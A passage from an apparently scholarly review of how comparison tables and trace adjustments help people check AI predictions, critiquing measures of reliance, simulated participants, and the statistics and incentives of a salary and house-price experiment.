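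It's doubtful whether 10, 10, 1 and 1 are good weights elsewhere. Faithfulness is a gap in the units of the prediction and disjointness is a count, so with these weights one more repeated change is penalized as much as a gap of 10 units. If the program works in thousands of dollars, that is $10,000, less than a tenth of the house model's mean error. In the energy example it would be 10 kWh, over four times the predicted consumption, and in the drug example 10 µM, more than the 5.3 µM by which the published trace missed its faithful endpoint. Rescaling all predicted values to a common spread would reduce the problem, but a salary trace that jumps between countries may still need different weights from a house trace that changes the living area.

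### Drug measurements as a standard of comparison

For drug sensitivity, these computations are the only direct evidence. The results indicate that trace adjustments come closer to the recorded IC50 values than the simpler versions. They can't show whether a biologist would notice a bad prediction, or how she would interpret a step that changes the growth medium. How far the accuracy result can be trusted also depends on the model and the recorded values.

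The model's only attribute about a tumour's genes is DNA repair status. Two stomach cell lines with the same repair status, medium and growth type therefore get the same predicted IC50 for uprosertib, even if they respond differently in the dish. If one is used as the comparable for the other, the table has no steps, and its estimate is the comparable's recorded IC50.

An R² of 0.82 is compatible with knowing very little about cells. Suppose that half of the tests use a drug with an average IC50 of 50 µM and half use one with an average of 350 µM, and that the standard deviation across cell lines is 70 µM for each drug. A model that always predicts the drug's average then has an R² of

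150² ÷ (150² + 70²) = 0.82

It cannot predict which cell lines are sensitive to which drug, the information a researcher would most want when choosing the next experiment. Reporting R² separately for each drug would show how much the real model has this problem.

Test cases can also differ in how new they are to the model. GDSC tests each drug on many cell lines, so if a random 80% of the rows were used for training, nearly every drug and cell line in the remaining 20% would also appear in the training data. Setting aside whole cell lines is a harder test, similar to predicting drug sensitivity for a new tumour sample. Setting aside whole drugs resembles the search for new compounds. Zhang and colleagues state that they used 80% for training but give no separate results for unseen cell lines or unseen drugs. This model might lose little accuracy on new cell lines, since it uses only broad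 categories. For a new drug, the name would give the model no useful information, so its prediction would have to rely on the molecular target and the pathway, and drugs that share a target can differ greatly in strength. A trace from a familiar drug to a new one would still show an exact figure for the change of drug, with almost no data to support it.

Measurement error in the recorded IC50s also limits the check. If that error is unrelated to all the information available to the model, the highest R² the model can reach, even by predicting every true IC50 exactly, is the share of the recorded variation that reflects real differences. This share equals the correlation between two independent measurements of the same cases. Under this condition, an R² of 0.82 is possible only if repeated measurements correlate at 0.82 or better.

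This holds only for errors that vary between measurements. A laboratory that always uses the same dose range, waiting time and curve-fitting program will repeat any bias these introduce, and a model trained on its data can learn that bias. Another laboratory might obtain a different IC50 for the same drug and cell line, particularly where the curve extends beyond the highest dose tested. Good agreement with GDSC's own records does not show how large such differences are.

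Noise also makes the residual a weaker warning. Let n be the variance of the measurement error divided by the variance of the model's error, and let r be the correlation between the model's errors on similar cases, with both errors taken relative to the true values. On the assumptions behind the earlier 1/(k + 1) condition, correcting the AI's prediction by the average residual of k comparables brings it closer to the truth only if

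r > (1 + n) ÷ (k + 1)

Without noise, this is the same as the earlier condition. If the noise is as large as the model's error, n is 1, and the correlation would have to be above 1 with one comparable, which is impossible, or above 0.4 with four. The published drug table has only one comparable, so its residual of 4.6 µM is a weak reason to doubt the prediction unless the measurement is considerably more accurate than the model. The same applies to buildings with unreliable meters.

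### Software in place of participants

Experiments with people are expensive and can fail, as the energy pilot did. Simulated participants may avoid these problems. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained machine-learning models ("agents") on the information that a participant would see. In one task, the agent had to determine whether increasing a given attribute would raise a prediction. Agents given LIME explanations were right 93% of the time after four training examples and 99.7% after 1,000. Agents given other explanations or none never exceeded 65%.

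People who did the same task scored 69% with LIME and between 41% and 49% otherwise. The agents' scores had correctly identified LIME as the most useful explanation, but greatly overstated how well people would do with it. An agent's score measures how much usable information a display contains, and people may use only part of that information. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using their agents to decide which explanations to test in a user study.

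Large language models don't need such training, because a researcher can describe the task in words and ask the model to act as a participant. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, did this with 14 models and adaptations of five earlier human studies. They tested whether a model would rank the types of explanation by usefulness in the same order as people had, but didn't expect it to match people's scores. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average correlation over all models and studies was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.67.

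In the study closest to the comparison tables, participants judge whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They get no AI advice, advice with LIME weights, or advice with examples of two similar people, showing each person's actual income class and the AI's prediction. People had done best with the similar cases and worst with LIME. The models' average agreement with that order was 0.67.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because three conditions have only six possible orders and a random one has an even chance of scoring at least 0.5. Four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine scored 0.5 because they swapped two neighbouring conditions, and for six models the interval extended below zero. All 14 estimates were positive, which would be very unlikely if each model were guessing independently, but models trained on much the same text are hardly independent.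 The condition without an explanation also had no AI advice, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing similar cases from the benefit of seeing the prediction.

Kenny and colleagues ran a second reliance task, in which the participant guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The language models did this so well unaided that explanations could improve their performance very little, and the main analysis leaves the task out. A more capable model can therefore be a worse stand-in for a person who needs help. On the income task, the small open model Mistral Small 3.2 matched the human order, but GPT-5.5 did not.

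Simulation could still help in designing the energy and drug tables. A researcher could plant an error in an energy prediction, for instance by reversing the effect of temperature, and ask several language models to assess the table with and without its steps. If none of them noticed the error even with the steps shown, she would have good reason to redesign the table before recruiting building engineers. For the drug table, an agent like Chen and colleagues' could learn from thousands of GDSC cases to guess whether the AI's error exceeds some limit, first from the comparables' residuals alone and then with the steps added. Any improvement would show how much the steps help a user who makes full use of them. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses from a language model were usually enough to settle its own ranking, so researchers could test many variants.

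None of this would show how often people accept a bad prediction. A ranking can be right even if every rate behind it is wrong, and a company needs the rate to decide whether its salary analysts should have a second reviewer. A hundred answers from one language model are also not equivalent to answers from a hundred people with different knowledge and patience. Models also make reading errors. In a sample of 420 responses from another of the five studies, 21% contradicted numbers, rules or settings that the model had been given, ranging from none for GPT-5.5 to 43% for Qwen3-VL. People misread tables too, but there is no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

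Kenny and colleagues also state when a simulated ranking is certain to be right. Let H₁ and H₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the language model's averages differ from them. The order is safe if

|e₁ − e₂| < |H₁ − H₂|

Two measurements that are too high by the same amount still show which quantity is larger. Consistent with this, the language models agreed with people more often where the human difference was large. But applying the condition to an energy or drug table requires knowing how much better people do with one version than with another, which takes an experiment with people.

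## How studies measure whether people check a prediction well

Whether someone checked a prediction well can depend on the measure. In an invented example, a salary analyst looks at the attributes of an employee who earns $80,000 and guesses $70,000. She then sees the AI's prediction of $100,000 with a comparison table, and settles on $90,000. Her final answer is half as far from the truth as the AI's, but no closer than her first guess, and she has moved two-thirds of the way towards a prediction that is $20,000 too high.

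In the formulas below, y is the actual value, m is the AI's prediction, u₁ is the first guess and u₂ is the final estimate, all in thousands of dollars.

### Accuracy and the pull of the AI's number

Absolute error captures the simplest meaning of checking:

final error = |u₂ − y| = |90 − 80| = 10

The AI's error is 20 and the first guess's error is 10. Researchers who compared the analyst with the AI alone would report a success, while those who compared her with people working without AI would find no benefit.

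Deviation is a measure of reliance:

deviation = |m − u₂| = |100 − 90| = 10

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used it in experiments on New York apartment prices. They looked for small deviations on ordinary apartments and large ones where the model had made a serious mistake. An average over all cases would mix the two and reveal nothing about calibrated trust. Deviation also can't distinguish an analyst whom the AI persuaded from one who thought $90,000 all along. For that, researchers need the first guess:

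weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁| = 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, 1 means they adopted its prediction, and 0.5 means they averaged it with their first guess. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the AI's prediction, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out. It is erratic when the two are close. If they differ by 1, for example, changing a first guess of 99 to a final answer of 97 gives a weight of 2. The weight also doesn't show whether the person moved toward or away from the AI's prediction. If the analyst had lowered her answer to $50,000 after seeing the prediction, her weight of advice would again be 0.67.

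In this case, a weight of (80 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70) = 0.33 would have given the actual value, so she gave the AI's prediction twice the ideal weight. She couldn't have known that at the time, but over many cases researchers can compare how much weight people give to accurate and inaccurate predictions. A table that helps people calibrate their trust should widen the difference.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

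The most direct test of error detection is to ask participants to flag the predictions they think are badly wrong. This gives two rates:

hit rate = wrong predictions flagged ÷ all wrong predictions

false-alarm rate = right predictions flagged ÷ all right predictions

The second rate matters because anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything. Suppose people flag 80% of wrong predictions and 60% of right ones with one table, and 50% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones with another. They catch more errors with the first table but are better at telling wrong predictions from right ones with the second. A company's choice between them would depend on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless review.

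When predictions are numbers, researchers also have to decide how large an error makes a prediction wrong. The AI's error of $20,000 is a quarter of the employee's pay, but it is slightly below the $22,000 mean error of the salary model in the Comparables study. Flagging the prediction is a hit if "wrong" means off by more than $15,000, but a false alarm if it means off by more than $25,000.

Many studies don't ask for flags and work from the first and final answers instead. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a pair of rates for this, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines term by term:

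relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Cases where the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong don't count. In the salary case, the result therefore depends on the margin of error allowed for a number to count as right. With a margin of $15,000, the first guess is right, the AI is wrong and the final answer is right, so the case counts as a full success for self-reliance, even though the analyst moved two-thirds of the way to the AI's number. The case doesn't count with a margin of $5,000, because all three numbers are wrong, or with a margin of $25,000, because all three are right. Researchers who use these rates for salaries or energy use should report them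 for several margins.

Researchers have no agreed standard for measuring whether people check a prediction well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three schemes for labelling the same behaviour. If a person's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong but the final answer is right, one scheme labels this appropriate reliance, another labels it beneficial under-reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues' scheme omits it. Eight of the studies used the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the AI's. Eight used the switch fraction, which the same paper defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. These fractions can't measure calibration because they don't depend on whether the AI was right.

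An overall score can also rise without people getting better at catching the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations had no detectable effect on participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong.

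Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging people's reliance on an AI by whether its prediction turned out to be right. If the AI is right in nine out of ten similar cases, following it is sensible even in the case it gets wrong. They also note that researchers often blame overreliance when people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, which is contradictory because those people would have done better by following the AI more.

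Their solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose the occasions. Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions about salaries. In 60 of them, the available information implies a 90% chance that the AI is right, and in the other 40 a 40% chance. Always following the AI gives 54 + 16 = 70 right answers. An ideal reasoner follows it on the 60 and overrules it on the 40, which gives 54 + 24 = 78. The real analyst also follows it 60 times, but she picks the occasions at random and gets only 42 + 12 = 54. Let R₀ be the 70, R the 78, B the analyst's 54, and Rᵐ the best result that anyone could achieve while following the AI as often as she does, here also 78. Then

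reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) = 0

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = 24 ÷ 8 = 3

By the usual count, the analyst over-relies on the AI, because she accepts 18 of its 30 wrong answers. But she would do even worse if she followed it less often and still chose at random when to do so. Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, but most of the loss came from people choosing poorly which questions to follow the AI on. The framework would need changes to fit salary estimates, because it only covers choices between a person's own answer and the AI's, and someone estimating a salary can settle on a third figure, such as $90,000.

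### Guessing the model's output

Model understanding has its own measure. Before participants see the AI's prediction, they guess what it will be, and the researchers calculate

simulation error = |m − g|

where g is the guess. If the analyst expected the AI to predict $95,000, her simulation error is 5. That is a good score, and it means she knew that the AI would value this employee far more highly than she did. She still ended up at $90,000.

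In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) found that different measures gave different results in a study of house prices. Some of the 236 participants saw counterfactuals that gave ranges of attribute values. With the prediction and explanation on screen, this group estimated prices more accurately than the group without explanations. When participants next saw only the house and had to guess both its price and the AI's prediction, the groups did not differ on either. In the last block, the group with ranges let the AI decide more often, at least when participants could see all the attributes. Röber and colleagues interpret the more accurate price estimates as better understanding of the model, and the greater use of the AI as greater trust. However, understanding had not improved as measured by simulation error, the gap between participants' guesses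 and the AI's prediction. Choosing the AI more often is also calibrated trust only if people choose it at the right times.

### Ranges that should be right 90% of the time

For the 90% credible intervals that Zhang and colleagues collected, the obvious test is coverage:

coverage = ranges that contain y ÷ all ranges

An honest and well-informed person should reach about 90% coverage. Coverage measures whether people know how uncertain they are, which matters for deciding when to ask for a second opinion. Estimating coverage takes many cases, because over 20 cases even a perfectly calibrated person's coverage has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. People can also easily reach 90% dishonestly, by giving nine very wide ranges and one tiny one.

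The interval score, also known as the Winkler score after the statistician Robert Winkler, combines width and misses. For a 90% range from l to h it is

interval score = (h − l) + 20 × (distance from y to the range, or 0 if y is inside)

A lower score is better. If the analyst gives $75,000 to $105,000, her score is 30. If she gives $88,000 to $92,000, the range misses the actual salary by $8,000 and her score is 4 + 20 × 8 = 164. With a factor of 20, she gets the best expected score by reporting her range honestly. Raising the lower limit by $1,000 always subtracts 1 from the score for width, but adds 20 whenever the actual salary is below the range. These effects balance on average when the chance of the salary being below the range is 5%. The same holds at the upper limit, so the best range leaves out 5% at each end.

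Zhang and colleagues used a different combined measure, correctness probability density. They treat the range as the middle 90% of a bell curve centred on its midpoint c, and calculate how high the curve is at the actual value:

σ = (h − l) ÷ 3.29

density = 1 ÷ (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − c)² ÷ (2σ²))

Higher is better. The wide range has a σ of 9.1 and a density of 0.024 per $1,000. The narrow one has a σ of 1.2 and a density of practically zero. In this case the density and the interval score agree, but their averages over many cases can disagree. Suppose that actual salaries really do vary around the analyst's midpoints with a standard deviation of 9.1, so that her wide ranges are honest:

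| Average over many cases | Honest ranges, $30,000 wide | Overconfident ranges, $4,000 wide |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 17% |
| Interval score (lower is better) | 38 | 113 |
| Density per $1,000 (higher is better) | 0.031 | 0.043 |

The overconfident analyst gets the higher average density because her occasional hits score up to 0.33, which outweighs her zeros. In general, if s is the true standard deviation around the midpoint, the average density is 1 ÷ √(2π(σ² + s²)), which rises as the ranges shrink. Taking the logarithm of each density before averaging would fix this, because a confident miss then lowers the average sharply. Zhang and colleagues took logarithms of width and midpoint error but list the density without one, and they don't report coverage. A higher average density in one group could therefore come from better estimates or just from narrower ranges. Their separate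 measure of midpoint error helps distinguish the two.

### What a study has to include

Studies need the right comparison groups as well as a good measure. All four groups in the Comparables experiment saw known cases with their actual values, the AI's predictions and the AI's errors, so the experiment can measure what adjustments add to comparables. To measure what the whole table adds, researchers need a group that sees only the AI's prediction. Kenny and colleagues likewise call for a control without explanations. A group without AI is just as important, because a wrong prediction can leave people worse off than no prediction.

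Groups should also have the same information apart from the feature under test. In the Comparables experiment, the interface displayed an estimate for the subject case, calculated differently in each group. Participants who copied that estimate would do better in groups where it was more accurate, without having checked anything. Researchers could measure how much the trace's steps contribute by adding a group that sees its final estimate but none of the steps.

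To measure error detection, researchers have to place known errors among correct cases, since a random sample may contain few large errors. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that made mistakes on 6 of 24 questions, at the same positions for every participant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their two unusual apartments last, because people trust a model less after seeing it fail. One of these, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was fictitious, so they could measure deviation on it but had no actual price for calculating final error. A test of comparison tables would need some errors that show up in the comparables' residuals and others that show up only in a step, such as the imaginary $60,000 for hybrid work.

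Weight of advice and the relative reliance rates require a first guess, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected answers in two or more steps. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for this guess just before each prediction, and participants who could see a simple model soon made first guesses closer to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the model's weights. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected all 12 first guesses before mentioning the model. Guessing first may also make people think harder about the case, so a study that requires it may overstate how well people check when the AI's prediction is on the screen from the start.

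Payment can distort the ranges people give. Zhang and colleagues paid £0.10 for each range that contained the actual value and was narrow enough, and during practice they warned participants whose range exceeded ±10% of that value. If this allows a total width of 20%, the analyst's honest range of $75,000 to $105,000 is too wide to earn the bonus, but she would expect a range of $82,000 to $98,000 to earn it 62% of the time. The bonuses were small, with a median of £0.60 on top of £6.00, but the practice warnings also encouraged narrow ranges. The rule applied to every group, so it doesn't obviously favour one table, but it makes width a doubtful measure of how certain people felt. Paying by interval score would avoid this problem.

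Finally, participants must know something that could help them spot a mistake. In 20 of the 22 reviewed studies they were lay people or crowd workers, and Raees and Papangelis report that 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. If such participants accept a faulty step, that is weak evidence of how a pay specialist would use the table. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with fake hotel reviews and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained very little by adding their judgement to the AI's. No explanation could therefore have made a participant working with the AI much better than the AI alone.

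### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Asking people whether they trust an AI or find its explanation helpful is much easier than measuring how well they check its predictions. The best-known evidence against relying on their answers comes from experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants saw photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. The AI explained its recommendation either with four similar meals, much like comparables without adjustments, or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

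Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient list than with similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred the list. Accuracy was similar with both explanations when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with the ingredient list. A team choosing by these ratings would have picked the ingredient list, even though people missed more of the AI's errors with it.

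A second experiment used a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real decision. Participants saw the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. They trusted the AI more when the explanation showed similar meals, and 62% preferred that version, but accuracy was 64% with both explanations. The proxy task reversed the ratings from the real task and did not reveal the difference in error detection. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study the explanation to guess the AI's answer but can skip it when making a real decision. Simulation error comes from the same kind of task, so it should also be treated with caution. The groups were small (65 people saw explanations in the real task), but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

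Stated confidence can mislead in the same way. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, participants reported more confidence in a simple model with visible weights than in a complex one with hidden weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both models' predictions equally closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment, so it was not a stable finding. Röber and colleagues measured trust by behaviour because, they write, people misread rating scales and give biased answers.

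*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported trust and how often they followed the AI's advice. Trust therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in following advice, but this doesn't measure how well people checked it. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If a new table raises trust ratings, people may check the AI's predictions less.

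Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside performance measures. Ratings are well suited to questions only users can answer, such as whether a table is tiring to read or which part confuses them. Zhang and colleagues collected separate ratings for the comparables, the adjustments and the details of the trace, which can help a designer identify the part that needs work. Ratings may also help predict whether people will open the table outside an experiment, when they aren't paid to read it.

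## The experiment with salary and house-price estimates

Zhang and colleagues ran their controlled experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid study participants. The 330 participants had a median age of 38, and 49% were women. Each person estimated either salaries or house prices and saw only one of four versions of the table: comparables alone, or comparables with linear regression, linear adjustments or trace adjustments. This made eight groups, averaging about 41 people. The researchers kept each person to one version because people tend to stick to the first style of explanation they learn. The number of comparables varied from one to four within each session.

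The researchers drew 100 cases from the full dataset. Each participant judged 20 cases, which gives 6,600 answers in all. The AI was trained on 80% of the data, so unless the researchers excluded those records, most of the test cases were in its training data. Models are usually more accurate on cases they were trained on, so participants may have seen fewer serious AI errors than the reported mean errors suggest.

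### A salary participant's session

On the first page, each participant in the salary groups was asked to act as a salary analyst and assign a salary to an employee. The page listed the six attributes and their possible values, such as 0 to 50 years of work experience. A tutorial then explained the table row by row. The published tutorial pages, which show the house-price version, describe the AI as a "decision tool" that is sometimes inaccurate. They recommend using the comparables as an anchor and warn that the estimate in the subject's column, marked with ≈, is not the actual value.

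The tutorial also explained that the tool shows fewer comparables when similar cases are harder to find. This may have made people less confident on cases with one comparable, whatever the table contained.

Participants then answered screening questions. People who saw only comparables had to judge, for instance, whether the tool had underestimated a comparable's price. The trace group also had to name the attribute that changed in the third step.

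She then practised on four cases, with one to four comparables. For each employee, she moved the two ends of a slider to mark the range she was 90% sure contained the actual salary. The software then showed the salary and whether her range contained it, and warned her if the range was too wide.

The 20 main cases worked the same way but without feedback. In the trace version, participants saw how much each difference from the employee added to or subtracted from a comparable's salary, and they could click a button to see the intermediate cases. They could also see the AI's prediction for the employee and how far off it had been on each comparable.

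After giving each range, participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, but Zhang and colleagues report no results for this question. At the end, participants rated the parts of the table for helpfulness and ease of use. The median participant took 52 minutes.

### What the researchers found

Zhang and colleagues put salaries and house prices on a common scale, then analysed the answers with linear mixed-effects models, a form of regression that allows for some people being better at the task and some cases being harder. Because they made up to ten comparisons, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, was .005 or less. The F statistic in the next table compares the observed differences with those expected by chance, and is around 1 when there is no effect.

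| Outcome | Effect of explanation type | Trace adjustments against the other versions | Salary against house prices | Does the effect of explanation type depend on the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the range's midpoint | F = 24.2, p < .0001 | Lower, p < .0001 | Higher for salary, F = 13.1, p = .0003 | F = 1.7, not significant |
| Width of the range | F = 4.8, p = .0030 | Narrower, p = .0008 | F = 0.3, not significant | F = 1.7, not significant |
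| Correctness probability density | F = 8.7, p < .0001 | Higher, p < .0001 | F = 2.8, not significant | F = 0.6, not significant |

People with trace adjustments gave narrower ranges than people with the other three versions, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth. The other three versions did about equally well, although Zhang and colleagues had expected linear adjustments to beat both comparables alone and linear regression. For each outcome, they report a single p-value for trace adjustments against the other versions, with no separate p-value for trace against linear adjustments, the closest competitor.

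Adding a second comparable improved every outcome. Error fell from one comparable to two (p < .0001), changed little from two to three (p = .0132, above the significance threshold) and rose from three to four (p = .0014). Ranges were narrower and density was higher with two comparables than with one, but neither improved further with three or four. A fourth comparable adds another column to read and is usually less similar to the subject case, and the experiment doesn't show which of these raised the error.

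Ratings were mostly positive and differed little between versions. In their summary of findings, Zhang and colleagues report that people found the comparables more helpful with trace adjustments than with the other versions, but in the text they report no significant differences. The text is right, because the p-value of .0412 is not significant by their own threshold. The F of 8.7 printed beside it is too large for that p-value in a sample of 330, where F would be about 2.8. The F for density is also 8.7, so someone probably copied it from the wrong row.

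### Does the result hold for salaries?

Zhang and colleagues report no separate test for salaries. They found that the effect of explanation type did not differ significantly between the two settings, but this alone doesn't prove that trace adjustments helped salary analysts. A test for such a difference is much less sensitive than a test of the overall effect, because it compares two estimates that each come from half the participants.

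The printed statistics allow a better answer. Let a be the advantage of trace adjustments for salaries and b the advantage for house prices, and suppose that both estimates have the same standard error e. The t statistic, an effect divided by its standard error, is then (a + b) ÷ (√2 × e) for the two settings combined and (a − b) ÷ (√2 × e) for the difference between them. Adding the two and dividing by √2 gives the t for salaries alone:

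t(salary) = a ÷ e = [t(combined) + t(difference)] ÷ √2

An F that covers four versions limits the t of any single comparison among them to √(3F). For error, the F of 1.7 means that t(difference) can't be below −2.3. The overall F and the p-value for trace adjustments put similar limits on t(combined). In the worst case for salaries, the results are as follows, where a t of about 2 is the usual minimum for significance:

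| Outcome | t for both settings combined | Lowest possible t for salaries alone |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the midpoint | 3.9 to 8.5 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| Width of the range | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Density | 3.9 to 5.1 | 1.8 to 2.7 |

The other three versions had about the same error, so trace adjustments account for most of the overall F, and the combined t for error is probably near the top of its interval. If it is, trace adjustments almost certainly reduced error in salary estimates too. The finding of narrower ranges is less secure, because house prices could account for most of it. These limits assume groups of equal size and equally noisy answers in both settings.

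People estimated salaries less accurately than house prices, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that houses may be easier to value. The AI was also less accurate on salaries, where its R² of 0.68 implies a typical error of √(1 − 0.68) = 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for house prices at an R² of 0.78. People who relied equally on the AI in both settings would therefore have made larger errors on salaries.

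Participants were further from the truth but did not give noticeably wider ranges. They were apparently about as certain, which is more worrying for anyone checking a salary.

### How large was the advantage?

The text and statistical tables don't state in dollars how much trace adjustments helped, but the same statistics allow a rough estimate. With about 82 people in the trace groups and 248 in the others, the difference, measured in standard deviations of participants' average scores, is t × √(1/82 + 1/248), or 0.127t. This gives between 0.5 and 1.1 for error and about 0.4 for width. By the conventions of psychology, these are medium to large effects for error and a small to medium one for width.

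The differences between versions could still be small in dollars. If most participants stayed close to the numbers on the screen, their average scores would be similar, and even one standard deviation might be only a small share of a salary. A company deciding whether to build these tables would want to know the average error in dollars for each version, and the AI's own average error on the same employees.

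### Where the advantage could have come from

Every version displayed an estimate for the subject case, and some participants may have copied it. Trace adjustments gave the most accurate estimates in the computations, so copying alone would have made the trace groups the most accurate.

The results only partly fit this explanation. Linear adjustments came second in the computations, so if everyone had copied, the people who saw them should also have come second, but they did no better than people who saw unadjusted comparables. The difference may have been too small to detect, or people may have ignored some linear adjustments because they looked too implausible.

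The adjusted values also gave trace participants a different impression of how certain the answer was. One published screen from the main session shows a house for which the AI predicts $376,800. A fourth comparable lies outside the picture, but the other three are visible:

| | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 | Comparable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | $519,000 | $430,000 | $255,000 |
| Adjusted price shown | $363,600 | $358,200 | $366,100 |
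| Adjusted price if the trace were faithful | $399,000 | $382,000 | $367,000 |

The three comparables' unadjusted prices span $264,000, but their trace-adjusted prices span only $8,000, so someone who sees the adjusted prices would naturally choose a narrow range. However, the last row, which adds each comparable's residual to the AI's prediction, spans $32,000, so the adjusted prices on this screen span only a quarter of the range that the AI's own predictions justify.

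Zhang and colleagues knew that people look at this spread, and included its logarithm in their models as a control. It was the strongest predictor of how wide people's ranges were (F = 260.6). Controlling for it is questionable, because the version of the table partly determines the spread. Suppose that everyone gives a range half as wide as the spread they see, and that trace adjustments halve the spread. Trace participants' ranges would then be half as wide as other people's, but controlling for the spread would make the version of the table appear to have no effect.

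The reported effects therefore exclude one of the main ways the table could influence people. This probably makes trace adjustments look less influential than they were, at least in their effect on width. It also complicates the comparison between one comparable and two, because a single value has a spread of zero and zero has no logarithm. Zhang and colleagues must have handled these cases, but they do not explain how.

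Screening may have favoured the trace groups. Their tutorial was longer and had extra questions, so if people who answered wrongly had to leave, those who remained may have been more attentive or better with tables than people in the other groups. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people failed in each group, and those numbers would show whether this happened.

It is also unclear whether the steps themselves helped, because the linear and trace versions differed both in their adjustment figures and in whether users could open the intermediate cases. The survey software recorded clicks and times on each page, so the researchers could check whether people who opened the trace did better than those who didn't. But people chose whether to open it, so any difference might come from the people themselves rather than from seeing the steps.

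### Better estimates and better checking

Zhang and colleagues' experiment succeeded in its aim of measuring the accuracy and confidence of people's estimates, but that success does not establish whether people also checked the AI better.

Their measure of accuracy gives little weight to the mistakes that a checker most needs to catch. They took the logarithm of each error before averaging, so cutting an error from $2,000 to $1,000 counts as much as cutting one from $60,000 to $30,000. This is a common way to handle a few extreme values, but it can reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, each analyst estimates 20 salaries:

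| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on 19 salaries | $10,000 each | $8,000 each |
| Error on the last salary | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Average error | $14,500 | $17,600 |
| Typical error from averaged logarithms | $11,200 | $9,400 |

Analyst B scores better on the logarithmic measure because she does slightly better on ordinary cases, even though her one serious mistake is twice as large. The advantage of trace adjustments could have arisen in the same way.

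Unlike Röber and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't establish that any version of the table is better than the bare prediction. They also don't report how participants compared with the AI.

The bonuses leave open the possibility that many participants did no better than copying the AI. Participants earned £0.10 for each range that was both right and narrow enough, so the median bonus of £0.60 corresponds to six such ranges. Someone who put a range of ±10% around each AI prediction for employees who earn about $80,000 would succeed whenever the AI was off by less than $8,000. With a mean error of $22,000, that would happen in about 23% of cases if the errors follow a bell curve, and in about 30% if they cluster more sharply around zero, which makes five or six successes in 20. This is only a rough benchmark, because salaries vary and the median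 includes people who estimated house prices.

The median participant's six successes in 20 also mean that at least 30% of their ranges contained the actual value. The actual share could be much higher, because a range that was too wide did not count as a success even when it contained the value. Without knowing that share, nobody can tell whether the narrower ranges in the trace groups reflected better knowledge or overconfidence.

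The reward for narrow ranges adds to this problem. A person who knew only the AI's prediction and its usual errors would need a range about $90,000 wide to be 90% sure that it included the actual salary, but for an $80,000 salary, the range could be at most $16,000 wide to earn the bonus.

According to *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), researchers should score answers by the same rule they use to pay for them, because the payment rule determines what an answer means. The exception is payment rules under which nobody can expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs, and the bonus for narrow ranges is not one of them.

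In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI and found that researchers usually set participants' pay without explaining how they chose the amount. They warn that money can replace the stakes of the simulated decision as participants' main motive. A real salary analyst who is unsure can give a wide range or ask a colleague, but this experiment rewarded neither.

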